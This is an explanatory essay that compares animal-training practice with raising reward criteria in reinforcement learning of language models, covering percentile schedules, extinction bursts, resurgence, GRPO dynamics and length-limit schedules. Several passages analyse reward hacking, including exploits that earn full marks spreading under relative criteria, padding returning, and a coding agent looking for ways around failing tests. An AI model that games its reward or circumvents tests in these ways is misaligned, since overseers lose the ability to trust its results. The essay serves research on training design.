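A dog that succeeds half the time would therefore move on too early after about one set in five. This mistake does little harm because the trainer can go back to the easier criterion. Developers can measure a language model's pass rate much more precisely. If 1,024 rollouts were independent, the standard error on a pass rate of 80% would be about 1.3 percentage points. The true error is larger because rollouts for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

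Laboratories also use a criterion of four successes in five, or 80%. In *The long-term impact of infant rearing background on the affective state*, marmosets moved to the next stage of training once they touched a tube on 80% of presentations over three consecutive days. In *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons' Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli*, pigeons at first received food at the end of each trial even if they hadn't pecked. The experimenters stopped this free food when the birds pecked on 80% of trials. Both experiments used 80% for convenience and did not compare it with 60% or 95%, so they are evidence that the convention is common and workable, but not that it is the best choice.

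Developers using GRPO have a separate reason to raise the criterion when the pass rate reaches around 80%. As the rate approaches 100%, fewer groups contain the failures an update needs.

In *How to Raise Criteria in Shaping*, Yablon (2024) points out that guidelines based on success rate don't specify how many minutes or attempts to spend at each level, or explain why an animal that keeps succeeding at one level should start offering something better. Rewarding one specific movement many times can narrow the animal's behaviour until the trainer has nothing better to select. Yablon's suggestions include rewarding attempts slightly above and slightly below the current criterion, which keeps the behaviour varied, and changing something in the surroundings.

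### How far to raise it, and what to do after a failure

The usual advice is to raise a criterion in small steps. In *The Ten Laws of Shaping*, first published in 1984, Pryor tells trainers to keep each increase small enough that the animal always has a realistic chance of reward. Donaldson explains that an animal loses interest if it rarely earns food, and says a beginner dog should earn about 8 to 12 rewards a minute.

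Like an animal, a language model needs some successes to learn from, but it can learn from far fewer than an animal needs to stay interested. A dog that keeps failing can wander off, which a model can't do. If every rollout in a GRPO group fails, the rewards leave the policy unchanged.

Bailey (2019), in *Practices Of Operant Conditioning, or Animal Training*, acknowledges that a criterion set too high makes rewards too rare, but advises trainers to raise it in as few steps as possible. Each reward for an intermediate behaviour strengthens it, and the stronger it gets, the more unrewarded attempts it takes to remove. In RL, a policy trained for a long time on a lenient criterion can likewise concentrate on a common solution that fails the strict one. Bailey also reports that, in his company's data, rewarding unwanted behaviour did more harm than failing to reward wanted behaviour. If the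 same holds for a policy, a stricter criterion that still rewards an exploit is worse than one that wrongly fails some honest responses.

Trainers agree more about raising one aspect at a time. Pryor and Bailey both advise against shaping for two criteria at once, and Donaldson separates a stay into duration, the trainer's distance and nearby distractions, usually changing one at a time. Pryor also advises temporarily relaxing the old criteria when introducing a new one. *Karen Pryor Clicker Training's Recognizing New Criteria* describes a 2014 revision that broadened this advice to any time something changes, because trainers often don't notice they have introduced a new criterion.

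In RL, the case for changing one part of the reward at a time is stronger than the case for relaxing old criteria. If developers change two parts at once and the policy starts behaving oddly, they can't tell which change is responsible. A trainer can safely let a dog sit a little crookedly while it learns to stay for longer, but relaxing an old criterion in RL could bring back an exploit that the criterion was meant to block.

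After a failure, most trainers go back to something easier. Pryor tells trainers to "go back to kindergarten", meaning to quickly review the whole process with easily earned rewards. In *Behavioral Training in First-Generation Long-Tailed Macaques*, trainers returned to the previous stage whenever a monkey lost a step or could not advance, and often began a session slightly below the level the monkey had last reached.

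Garrett (2023) disagrees in *Why You Should Change Your Strategy Rather Than Your Criteria*, calling it a huge mistake to make the task easier partway through training when things go badly. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Pryor also tells trainers to look for another procedure when one isn't working, and Bailey tells them to stop and reassess after two consecutive failures.

Laboratory work firmly supports the underlying principle that rewarding a behaviour makes it more frequent and withholding the reward eventually makes it less so. The rules about the size, order and timing of steps rest largely on what has worked for skilled trainers, and they change as practice changes. Pryor's original list told trainers to reward only some of an animal's successes before raising the criterion, partly so that a missed reward would be less of a shock. *Karen Pryor Clicker Training's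 The 10 Laws of Shaping Revisited* explains that she and a colleague dropped this rule because their academy was already teaching students to reward every success, and because small natural variations in the animal's movements and the trainer's timing produce enough missed rewards anyway. The same article reports Pryor's view that the "laws" should be called principles.

### Large, quick steps with pigeons

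Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980), in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, tested the size and pace of steps directly. Several pigeons pecked at a response area ten inches wide and received grain only for pecks at particular locations. The experimenters shaped the birds' pecking back and forth across the area by moving the rewarded location. They varied the size of each move from 0.5 to 3.0 inches and its timing from every 25 rewards to every 400, and compared these settings between birds and within the same bird.

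Eckerman and colleagues found that every step size they tested worked, but larger steps shifted the birds' pecking further. Rapid steps were about as effective as slow ones across the paces tested. The researchers concluded that this kind of shaping is most efficient when the criterion changes rapidly and in relatively large steps.

Larger, faster steps could save many rewards. Crossing ten inches in half-inch steps takes 20 steps, or 8,000 rewards at 400 per step. With three-inch steps, it takes four, or 100 rewards at 25 per step. These are the extremes of the two ranges, and a bird might not keep up with the fastest combination, but small, slow steps clearly use more rewards. If they don't make shaping more reliable, the extra rewards are wasted. The result therefore counts against a general rule that the smallest steps are best, and it supports Bailey's preference for as few steps as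 possible.

However, the task favoured large steps. A pigeon that can peck one spot can peck another three inches away, since only the aim differs. Pecks also scatter, so a few are likely to land in the new zone soon after the criterion moves. But shaping often has to produce behaviour that the learner has never performed.

Yablon gives an example in which a larger step would fail. A dog has learned to walk onto a bed and sit, and the trainer now wants it to lie down there. When the trainer stops rewarding the sit, the dog tries other things that have earned it food in similar situations. If it has never earned food by lying down, it won't try that. Yablon recommends spending a couple of days rewarding the dog whenever it happens to lie down anywhere, then returning to the bed. Similarly, if a language model never produces a response that meets the new criterion, developers would probably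 do better to train it on examples of such responses than to adjust the schedule.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about language models. The largest step covered less than a third of the response area, so the experiment did not test what happens when the criterion moves somewhere the bird almost never pecks. Moving the location back and forth also gave the birds repeated practice at following it, whereas a policy may go through only a few criterion changes in a training run. The experiment can show how quickly behaviour follows a criterion, but the birds had little opportunity for anything like reward hacking, because the location of a peck is easy to measure and hard to fake.

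Still, it suggests judging the size of a step by how often current behavior already meets the new criterion. A three-inch step may be small if a fair share of the bird's pecks already land there. For a policy, the equivalent measure is the share of current rollouts that would pass the new criterion, which developers can find by scoring recent rollouts under it before they make the change. They would also need to read some of the passing rollouts, because an exploit can make a step look easier than it is.

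### Letting current behaviour set the criterion

Percentile schedules turn this idea into a formula. John Platt developed the first of them in the 1970s. In *Shaping in the 21st century*, Galbicka (1994) proposed taking them from the laboratory into applied settings, where they would make shaping more consistent across trainers while keeping it sensitive to what each learner can do.

The trainer keeps a record of the learner's last m responses, ranked from worst to best, and rewards the next response only if it beats the one in k-th place. The new response then replaces the oldest one in the record.

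Suppose m = 10 and k = 5, and a pupil's last ten spells of work, in order of length, lasted 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 13, 15, 18, 20 and 31 seconds. The fifth is 12 seconds, so the next spell earns a reward if it lasts longer than that. Ten values divide the scale into eleven intervals: one below the lowest value, one above the highest and nine between neighbours. If the pupil's behaviour is stable and there are no ties, the next spell is equally likely to fall into any of them. Six of the eleven lie above 12 seconds, so the chance of a reward is 6/11, or about 0.55. In general, it is

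w = 1 − k/(m + 1).

A trainer can get a particular chance of reward, w, by setting k = (m + 1)(1 − w). Raising k to 8 in the example would cut the chance to 3/11, or about 0.27.

The formula gives the same answer whether the spells last ten seconds or ten minutes. As the pupil improves, longer spells replace shorter ones in the record, and the criterion rises with them. The criterion never exceeds what the pupil can do, and the trainer doesn't have to decide how far to raise it.

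Rewarding only a new "personal best" works much less well. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* (2020) warns that this common practice makes rewards very sparse. If performance is stable, the chance that the next response beats all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). After 20 responses, that chance is below 5%, and it keeps falling until the learner improves.

In *Response acquisition*, Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993) tested a percentile schedule on 30 rats. On each trial, a rat pressed a left lever as many times as it liked, then ended the trial by pressing a right lever. At first, a third of trials ended in food regardless of the number of left presses, and the rats averaged about three left presses per trial. The experimenters then began rewarding runs of left presses that came close to a target of 12. A run earned food if it was nearer the target than about two-thirds of the runs from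 the last 24 trials that fell on the same side of the target.

Within about 20 sessions, the average run reached just over ten presses. The chance of food per trial was still about a third, so the rats now made about 30 left presses per pellet, up from about nine, and most earned food more slowly than before. They could have done better by going back to single presses. But 29 of the 30 rats learned and kept up runs near the target, because at each moment a longer run was more likely to be rewarded than a shorter one.

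Rats whose runs varied more at the start also tended to reach half the target sooner, with a correlation of −0.51 between variability and the time taken, among the 26 rats that got there within 30 sessions. Variability did not help rats reach and hold the strictest level, three-quarters of the target, but few rats held it for long, so the evidence is thin. A policy with little variety left in its responses may similarly have trouble making initial progress towards a new criterion.

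The length of the record also matters. Galbicka and colleagues explain that a short record gives a poor estimate of the learner's current range, while a long one includes behaviour the learner no longer shows. In *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin (2007) tested different lengths in a classroom by measuring how long four students stayed engaged in a task, first without the schedule and then with it. The schedule was most effective with a relatively long record of 20 observations. Four students are too few to establish 20 as a general optimum, but the result shows that record length can affect whether the method works.

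### How far GRPO resembles a percentile schedule

GRPO also compares each response with the learner's current behaviour, using a group of rollouts sampled for the same prompt. The group often has 8 or 16 rollouts, close to the classroom record of 20, and all of them are current because the same version of the policy generated them. With a graded reward, the group's average serves as a moving criterion, and rollouts that score above it become more likely, however low the average is.

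Some apparent tightenings therefore have no effect. If a stricter judge takes 0.2 off every score in a GRPO group, the average also drops by 0.2 and every advantage stays the same. A stricter criterion can change what the policy learns from the reward only if it changes the differences between responses' scores. A percentile schedule is even less sensitive because it uses only the ranking, while GRPO also uses each score's distance from the average. GRPO also makes below-average responses less likely, whereas a percentile schedule only withholds the reward.

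The analogy fails when the reward is pass or fail, because a percentile schedule needs a graded measure, such as seconds or lever presses, to identify the best of a poor set of responses. If GRPO receives only zeros, it can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Developers whose pass mark is based on a graded score could set the mark by percentile, separately for each prompt. If a third of rollouts passed, about 99.8% of groups of 16 would contain both passes and failures, however strict the mark became.

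A relative criterion keeps the animal earning rewards, but it doesn't specify a final target. Galbicka and colleagues had to set the target run length of 12 themselves. Without it, a schedule that rewarded longer runs would have kept raising the required length for as long as the rats could produce longer runs. Rewarding a policy for answers shorter than its recent average has the same flaw, because the required length keeps falling as the answers get shorter. A target can introduce a different problem. Some rats overshot 12, after which shorter runs began to earn the food, and their run lengths rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern.

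The criterion can also fall. The one rat that failed to hold its gains reached runs of about 12 presses after ten sessions, then later fell back almost to where it had started. As its runs got shorter, they were compared with other short runs, so the chance of food stayed close to a third. A developer who set a pass mark by percentile and watched only the pass rate would miss a similar decline in quality. The underlying scores would show the decline if they still measured quality fairly.

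A relative criterion also fails to keep out an exploit that always gets full marks. Suppose that 0.5% of rollouts use the exploit and the criterion rewards the top third. At first, the exploit accounts for only 1.5% of the rewarded rollouts, far less than it would after a single jump to a very strict threshold. But it is always in the top third, so it keeps becoming more common relative to the honest responses that aren't. Once it makes up more than a third of the record, the cutoff equals the exploit's score, and no honest response with a lower score can earn a reward.

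## What happens when a learned behaviour stops paying

A percentile schedule keeps the chance of reward steady as the criterion rises, whereas abruptly raising a fixed criterion takes reward away from behaviour that used to earn it. Psychologists have long studied the extreme version of this, *extinction*, in which the experimenter stops rewarding a learned response altogether. Katz (2018) explains in *An Analysis of the Extinction-Induced Response Burst* that the response then declines, often to nothing. The animal may also briefly respond more than before, vary its behaviour more, or start or resume a different behaviour.

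Raising a criterion usually causes only partial extinction, because some responses still earn reward. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (2020) describes what happens when experimenters reward only responses that an animal rarely makes. The usual response goes unrewarded and weakens, so the animal is more likely to do something else, which may earn the reward. Shaping works in much the same way. Partial extinction therefore helps to produce the new behaviour.

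### Extinction bursts

Katz describes an apparent extinction burst, a temporary increase in a response that has just stopped earning reward, in an experiment by Holton (1961). Holton taught children to press a window for tokens they could exchange for prizes. When the tokens stopped, the children pressed harder over the next four trials than over the last four rewarded ones. But the equipment may explain the difference. Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, point out that during training Holton's apparatus stopped measuring each press once it was hard enough to earn a token, but during extinction it had no such cut-off.

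Clinical data suggest that extinction bursts are less typical than textbooks often imply. Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, examined 113 extinction data sets and found bursts in 24% of them. The share was 36% when extinction was the only treatment and 12% when therapists combined it with another procedure. A later analysis of self-injury, which Katz summarises, found bursts in 16 of 41 data sets (39%). Muething, Cariveau and colleagues (2024), in *Descriptive characteristics of extinction bursts*, reviewed 108 clinical cases and also found bursts in 24%. However, they found no consistent relation between bursts and the components of treatment, which casts some doubt on the idea that adding another procedure prevents bursts.

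Random variation could account for many of these bursts. Lerman and Iwata counted a burst if responding in any of the first three extinction sessions exceeded responding in all of the last five sessions before extinction. If withdrawing the reward had no effect and responding varied at random, the highest of the eight sessions would be one of the three extinction sessions 3/8 of the time, or 37.5%. Extinction normally reduces responding, so chance alone should produce fewer bursts than that, and some of the recorded bursts are probably real, though we can't tell how many from the count alone.

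Whether a burst is detected also depends on the time window. Nist and Shahan (2021), in *The extinction burst*, reanalysed earlier data and ran two experiments in which rats earned food for every lever press or every fifth press. They found bursts considerably more often when they compared response rates in the first minute of extinction than when they compared whole sessions. Katz exposed six pigeons to at least five rounds of extinction each and found no bursts in the whole-session rates. Some bursts appeared in the first minute, but not consistently, even in the same bird.

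Nist and Shahan also found more bursts when they included eating time in the response rate before extinction. An invented example shows why. Suppose a rat takes one second to press a lever and five seconds to eat the pellet it earns, so it makes ten presses a minute. When the food stops, the rat slows to one press every two seconds and makes 30 presses in the first minute. Its response rate has tripled if eating time is counted, but halved from 60 presses a minute if eating time is left out. If the rat makes only another 30 presses in the rest of a half-hour session, it averages two a minute over the session, and there is no burst by either method.

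Timothy Shahan's theory attributes bursts to this competition between activities. It builds on the matching law, which holds that animals divide their time among activities according to how much reward each one brings. Eating competes with pressing for the rat's time. Stopping the food removes that competition at once, while the value of pressing declines more gradually, so pressing can rise briefly before it falls. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, argue that a version of the law that weights experiences by recency can explain why estimates of how common bursts are vary so widely.

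Two sets of experiments support the theory. In *The extinction burst: Effects of reinforcement magnitude* (Shahan and colleagues, 2025), rats earned either one or six pellets at a time. They responded more slowly for six pellets, but their response rate rose more in the first minute after the food stopped. Toler (2025), in *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, trained rats and pigeons to earn food with every response. Every animal appeared to show a burst in the raw counts, but no burst remained after Toler excluded responses that would have overlapped with eating. In a second experiment, bursts were weaker when pigeons could still eat, whether the food was free or earned with another response.

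Even if extinction bursts begin as a by-product of having more free time, animals can learn to keep bursting when it is rewarded. *Shaping the extinction burst* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 rats went through extinction repeatedly. Bursts persisted in later rounds when they led to the return of food, and gradually disappeared when they didn't.

### More varied behaviour

The evidence that extinction makes behaviour more varied is more consistent. In an experiment by Antonitis (1951), described by Katz, rats could earn food by poking their noses anywhere along a 50-centimetre slot. Over the course of 225 rewarded pokes, the rats settled into a narrower range of locations. When the food stopped, their pokes spread out again and stayed more varied for all four extinction sessions. Eckerman and Lanson (1969) found that the location of pigeons' pecks also became more variable, both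 in extinction and when only some pecks earned food. Rewarding only some pecks is closer to tightening a reward criterion, since some responses still earn reward under a stricter criterion.

Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, measured this spread as entropy, which researchers also use for language models. Six rats each had five levers, but only the middle one produced condensed milk. Entropy would be zero if a rat used only one lever and about 2.3 bits if it used all five equally. It ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 bits during training and from 1.1 to 2.0 bits during extinction. The new chamber used for extinction probably contributed to this increase, because the rats' behaviour became less varied when they returned to the original chamber, still without milk.

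Earlier changes of criterion can affect which way behaviour spreads. Alessandri and Lattal asked 15 students to press a force sensor with one thumb for points worth a cent each. Each student's target was a percentage of a personal standard based on how hard they could press. For five students, the target range fell in stages from 100–125% of the standard to 50–65%. Five others had the high range throughout, and the remaining five had the low range. When the points stopped, the students' presses became more variable but showed no systematic burst.

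The students whose target had been falling made many more presses below 50% than the others, so they were pressing more softly than any earlier target had required. Alessandri and Lattal suggest that a missing point had become a cue to press more softly, because that was how these students had regained their points after each earlier change. The result is tentative, with five students in each group, but it suggests that a series of changes in one direction can teach a learner to keep going in that direction when reward stops, even if doing so no longer helps.

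### The return of older behaviour

*Resurgence* is the return of an older, suppressed behaviour when conditions get worse for a newer one. Benavides and colleagues describe an experiment by Diaz and colleagues in which rats first earned food by pressing the middle lever of seven. The experimenters then stopped rewarding lever presses and rewarded chain pulling instead. When they stopped rewarding chain pulling too, the rats temporarily went back to pressing the levers. They spread their presses across the seven levers much as they had during the original training.

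In rats, resurgence is stronger when experimenters cut the reward for the newer behaviour more deeply. This is some of the most direct animal evidence for small changes, but clinical evidence shows that small changes don't prevent resurgence. Briggs and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules during functional communication training*, studied people who had learned to ask for what they wanted instead of using destructive behaviour. Therapists then gradually made rewards for asking less available. Destructive behaviour returned in 76% of cases and at 42% of the individual steps.

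These figures are higher than those for bursts partly because the definitions differ. Briggs and colleagues compared destructive behaviour at each step with its level at the previous step, when treatment had already reduced it. Lerman and Iwata compared behaviour with its level before treatment, when it was still rewarded. The return of an old behaviour can therefore be a serious problem without counting as a burst.

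Practice at going without the newer reward may reduce resurgence. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) note in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* that earlier research achieved this by alternating between sessions that rewarded the newer behaviour and sessions that didn't.

### Why GRPO has no burst of its own

GRPO gives no reason to expect that a policy will temporarily produce more of a response that has just stopped earning reward, though this is the most direct prediction from animal behaviour. If every rollout in a group fails, the rewards produce no update and the old response stays as common as before. If some pass, training makes the old response less likely.

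The best-supported explanation of extinction bursts in animals is that withdrawing a reward frees the time spent consuming it, leaving more time for responses. This doesn't apply to the policy either, because receiving a reward takes none of its time and the developers decide how many rollouts it produces.

Momentum in the optimiser could produce something slightly like a burst. The optimiser is the part of the training software that turns each learning signal into a change in the model, and many optimisers partly repeat the direction of recent updates. At a common setting, this carried-over movement shrinks by 10% with each update. If every group suddenly failed after a long series of identical updates, the remaining movement would total about nine normal updates (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). The old response could keep becoming more common during that time.

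In practice, the effect should be much smaller, because RL updates are noisy and don't all point in the same direction. The effect also depends on nearly every group failing, since any group that contains a pass pushes the policy away from failing responses.

### Variety rises only if something passes

When a learned answer stops earning reward, a policy's outputs can become more varied before they narrow again. Suppose a policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answers B and C 5% of the time each, and developers tighten the criterion so that only C passes. The policy's entropy starts at about 0.57 bits. When C reaches 50%, entropy is above 1 bit because A and B share the other half. Entropy then falls towards zero as C's share approaches 100%.

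A temporary rise in entropy after a tightening can therefore be a normal part of switching from one common response to another, and is not necessarily a sign of instability. It also does not show that the switch is good, since entropy would follow the same path if C were an exploit.

If none of A, B and C passes, the comparison with animals doesn't hold. A rat that can't earn food tries other places and movements, which may help it find something that works. When every rollout fails, the rewards don't lead a GRPO policy to vary its responses in this way. The policy keeps sampling A 90% of the time until a rare response passes, training on other prompts changes it, or the developers intervene, for example by making sampling more random. A severe tightening is therefore more likely to leave a GRPO policy stuck than to make it behave erratically.

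PPO is somewhat closer to the animal case, because a critic that still predicts the old reward can lower the probability of whatever the policy has just sampled. Most of those samples will be the old behaviour, and the probability they lose goes to other responses. This can make the policy's behaviour more varied even when no response meets the stricter criteria. It still wouldn't be an extinction burst, because the old behaviour would tend to become less common.

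In *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction* (2021), pigeons mostly persisted with a learned choice during their first session of extinction but tried alternatives intermittently. A simple model that combined associative learning with always taking the currently strongest choice reproduced both patterns, so explaining them may not require frustration or a separate drive to explore. But unrewarded choices can lose strength in this model, whereas when every response in a GRPO group fails, the rewards don't weaken any of them.

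### How older behaviour could return in a policy

A KL penalty can produce something like resurgence. Suppose the reference model writes answers in an old style 50% of the time and in a newer style 5% of the time. If developers reward only the newer style, with a penalty strength of β = 0.25, the best policy uses the newer style 74% of the time and the old one 14% of the time.

The developers then tighten the criterion so far that no answer passes. With no reward to oppose it, the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If training continued long enough, the old style would return to 50% of answers, although it had never earned any reward. Tightening in smaller steps would prevent this if some answers in the newer style could pass at each step. Without a KL penalty, this pull doesn't exist.

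An old exploit could return in another way. A policy might have padded its answers early in training, then mostly stopped after finding a better way to earn reward. If a stricter criterion rejected answers that used the newer method but accepted some padded ones, GRPO would make padding more common again, even though the developers had not relaxed any rule. In animals, an old behaviour can return even when no behaviour is rewarded, but padding would return here only if some padded answers earned reward under the new criterion.

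### Reacting to failure within a rollout

An animal notices when food stops coming and can change what it does within seconds. A language model that writes a single answer can't react this way, because training calculates the reward after the answer is finished and doesn't show it to the model. The model's behaviour changes only when an update changes its parameters.

An agent that can test its work and try again, by contrast, can react to failure during a task. If a coding agent runs a set of tests and they fail, the failure message becomes part of the text it responds to. It may then repeat the same approach, try something new or look for a way around the tests. This is not learning in the sense that GRPO is, because it requires no change to the model's parameters. The model acquired these reactions in earlier training.

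Stricter tests can make such an agent appear to have a burst even when its habits haven't changed. Suppose it can make up to ten attempts per rollout and stops as soon as one passes. If each attempt has a 50% chance of passing honestly and a 1% chance of passing through an exploit, the agent makes about 2.0 attempts per rollout. If stricter tests cut the chance of an honest pass to 10%, it makes about 6.3. As with the rat that no longer stops to eat, the agent makes more attempts because success interrupts it less often.

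The extra attempts do increase reward hacking, though. Each one carries a 1% chance of an exploit, so the share of all rollouts that end in an exploit rises from about 2.0% to 6.3% before the first training update. Among rollouts that pass, the share rises from 2.0% to 9.1%. If each rollout allowed only one answer, a stricter criterion would at first raise only the share among passing rollouts.

If an exploit passes after several failed attempts, GRPO reinforces the whole rollout, including the failures and the decision to keep trying, so the agent may learn to turn to the exploit sooner. The analogy with extinction bursts is strongest here. The rats in *Shaping the extinction burst* kept bursting when it brought back their food, and an agent's reaction to failure can likewise become a lasting habit if it leads to a pass. Raising the criterion in smaller steps would reduce the number of extra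 attempts only if the agent became better at passing without exploits between steps.

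## Lowering a length limit at once or in steps

Smaller steps help only if the policy improves between them. Experiments that train models to write shorter answers are well suited to testing this, because developers can lower a length limit to the same final value in one step or in several. Two projects have compared these approaches, and in both, the stepped versions mostly achieved a better combination of accuracy and length. Neither measured reward hacking.

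### One limit or three

In ThinkPrune, Hou and colleagues rewarded a response only if a correct answer appeared within its first L tokens. In one version, they set L to 2,000 from the start. In another, they lowered L from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 over three rounds, starting each later round from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the previous round.

In each round of the stepped version, they chose the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those whose accuracy on a set of competition problems was no more than 10% below the original model's. The 10% was relative, so a model that started at 40% could fall to 36%. The comparison was always with the original model, so the stepped version could not lose another 10% in each round. They used the same rule to pick the final model in the one-step version.

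The experiments covered a small Qwen model that had learned to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1; DeepScaleR, which is the same small model after further RL; and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model that had also been through RL. The table shows average accuracy on four maths benchmarks and average response length. Test responses could run to 32,768 tokens, which is why the averages are well above 2,000.

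| Model | Before training | 2,000 at once | 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

With DeepScaleR, the stepped version was 1.5 points more accurate at almost the same length, and it was ahead on all four benchmarks. With the distilled model, it was half a point more accurate, and its answers were 23% shorter. QwQ-32B gained no accuracy from the steps, though its answers were 7% shorter. Hou and colleagues suspect that the limit was too tight for this model, whose accuracy on one benchmark fell sharply once its answers dropped below a certain length. If so, smaller steps would not help, because the limit would still leave too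 little room to solve the problem.

The stepped models may also have done better because they trained for longer. They went through three rounds of training, and Hou and colleagues don't report how many updates each round contained. This is a particular concern for the distilled model, which had not been through RL before and might have improved with more of it.

Hou and colleagues examined how the stepped training changed the small distilled model's answers. Phrases that signal hesitation became much rarer and phrases that signal checking became slightly rarer, while the text remained about as predictable to another language model as before. This suggests the answers had not turned into gibberish, but it doesn't show whether training at 2,000 tokens from the start would have produced more exploits.

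### One drop, three or seven

Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps in every run, lowering its target length from 256 tokens to 87 in one, three or seven drops. Within each run, every drop cut the target by the same proportion. The table gives average results over five maths benchmarks, and accuracy on MATH500 (competition problems) and GSM8K (grade-school problems).

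| Drops | Size of each drop | Average accuracy | Average length | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 52.4% | 248 tokens | 9.8% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 30% | 57.9% | 135 tokens | 37.4% | 86.2% |
| 7 | 14% | 57.9% | 115 tokens | 38.4% | 84.7% |

The single drop's lower average accuracy comes entirely from MATH500. On the other four benchmarks, the averages are 63.1%, 63.1% and 62.7%. The difference in length is more consistent, since the single-drop model wrote longer answers on every benchmark. Going from three drops to seven shortened the answers a little more without improving average accuracy.

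Hammoud and colleagues call the single drop "slow decay" and attribute its poor result on MATH500 to tightening too late. The first cut did come latest in that run, at step 300, but it took the target straight to its final value of 87 tokens. The runs with three and seven drops reached that value at steps 450 and 525. The single-drop model therefore trained longest at the final target and still wrote the longest answers.

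The shape of the reward may explain this. The length reward is highest at the target and falls linearly to zero at twice the target. After the drop from 256 to 87, all responses longer than 174 tokens scored zero for length. Because a 180-token response scored no better than a 250-token one, a policy that had spent 300 steps learning to write about 256 tokens had little to guide it towards shorter answers. After a 30% cut, a 256-token response still earns 57% of the length reward, and a slightly shorter one earns slightly more. The single-drop model averaged 178 tokens on GSM8K, close to the point where the reward begins to favour shorter answers. This explanation follows from the formula and accounts for answer length, but not for the loss of accuracy on MATH500.

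A model trained with a target of 87 tokens from the start did learn to write answers of about that length on GSM8K. This may be because its answers had not already settled around 256 tokens, or because it trained at the lower target for the whole run. Its accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 86.2% for the model whose target was lowered three times.

Hammoud and colleagues also compared three drops of equal proportion with three drops of roughly equal size in tokens. The equal-sized drops gave higher average accuracy (60.0% against 57.9%) and slightly longer answers. They describe this schedule as gentler, but its last drop, from about 143 tokens to 87, is a 39% cut, larger than any in the other schedule. The equal-sized schedule also allows more tokens through the middle of training, so its higher accuracy may come from that looser limit.

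### When to start tightening

If the limit is too tight at the start, the policy can get stuck. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with limits of 128 and 256 tokens. The average reward stayed near zero for tens to hundreds of passes through the training data. It began to rise just as responses suddenly became shorter, and the model eventually learned to answer with little reasoning, which is not what developers would want if their goal was more efficient reasoning. The long period of near-zero reward fits the prediction that a severe criterion is more likely to leave a GRPO policy stuck than to make it behave erratically.

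Several methods therefore let the policy learn to solve problems before training it to be brief. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) starts with a bonus for longer answers, waits until validation accuracy stops improving, and then introduces a length penalty that grows gradually. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) also pursues the two goals in separate stages, arguing that shortening answers reduces entropy while exploring new solutions increases it.

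Other schedules bring back larger limits after lowering them. *SIRI* (2025) repeatedly lowers and raises the limit. One of its schedules moves smoothly between the two extremes but pauses at each, which gives the policy time to regain accuracy at the lowest limit and to explore at the highest. *BudgetThinker* (2025) lowers the limit in stages and finishes with a phase that mixes all the earlier limits, so that the model doesn't forget how to use the larger ones.

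*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compared length penalties of three strengths. The stronger ones shortened answers faster but reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. This supports shortening answers more slowly, although a stronger penalty also favors shorter answers in the long run, so the experiment didn't vary speed alone.

### A target that follows the policy down

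A hand-set limit stays fixed once developers stop lowering it. Some methods instead base the target on the policy's own responses, much as a percentile schedule does with an animal's responses, so the target keeps tightening as the policy changes.

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, sample eight responses to each problem and set the target at the length of the shortest correct one. If none is correct, the target is the average length of the group. The reward is

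r = α · c − β · |length − target|,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the values they used for their larger model, α = 2 and β = 0.001, missing the target by 500 tokens costs a quarter of what a correct answer earns. They trained this 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and a smaller one for 300. Responses became 50% to 80% shorter, with little loss of accuracy overall.

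*Beyond Token Length* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in longer training with ShorterBetter, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was stable for the first 200 steps and then fell as its responses kept getting shorter. The responses were still shrinking after 600 steps, and eventually the thinking section, where the model works through a problem before answering, was empty.

A slower pace would not prevent this. Suppose all responses are correct and their lengths are spread evenly between 20% below and 20% above the average. The shortest of eight will typically be about 16% below the average. If each round of training moves the average all the way to that length, an average of 4,000 tokens falls to about 740 after ten rounds. If each round moves it only a tenth of the way, no step is larger than 2%, but the average still reaches 740 after about 108 rounds.

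Answer length should stop falling when shorter answers start to be wrong, but that may happen too late. On easy problems, very short answers can remain correct, so the policy keeps learning to shorten them and can start to shorten its answers to problems that need more reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to be brief on maths problems also wrote 22% to 35% less on tests of coding, logic, instruction following and general knowledge.

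Li and colleagues' method is more cautious than ShorterBetter. It penalizes only rollouts longer than the median, and only when all the rollouts for a problem are correct. Even so, prolonged training led to collapse in every experiment, and the model gave wrong answers immediately, without reasoning. Li and colleagues varied the share of training devoted to shortening answers from 10% to 90%. Larger shares caused earlier collapse, and even the smallest share only delayed it.

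They call this failure "advantage hacking" and suggest that the policy learns to give wrong answers because these escape the length penalty. But under their formula, a correct answer never scores lower than a wrong one. Another part of their explanation seems more convincing: shortening spreads from easy problems to hard ones, and once every rollout on a hard problem fails, the reward can't push the policy back toward reasoning.

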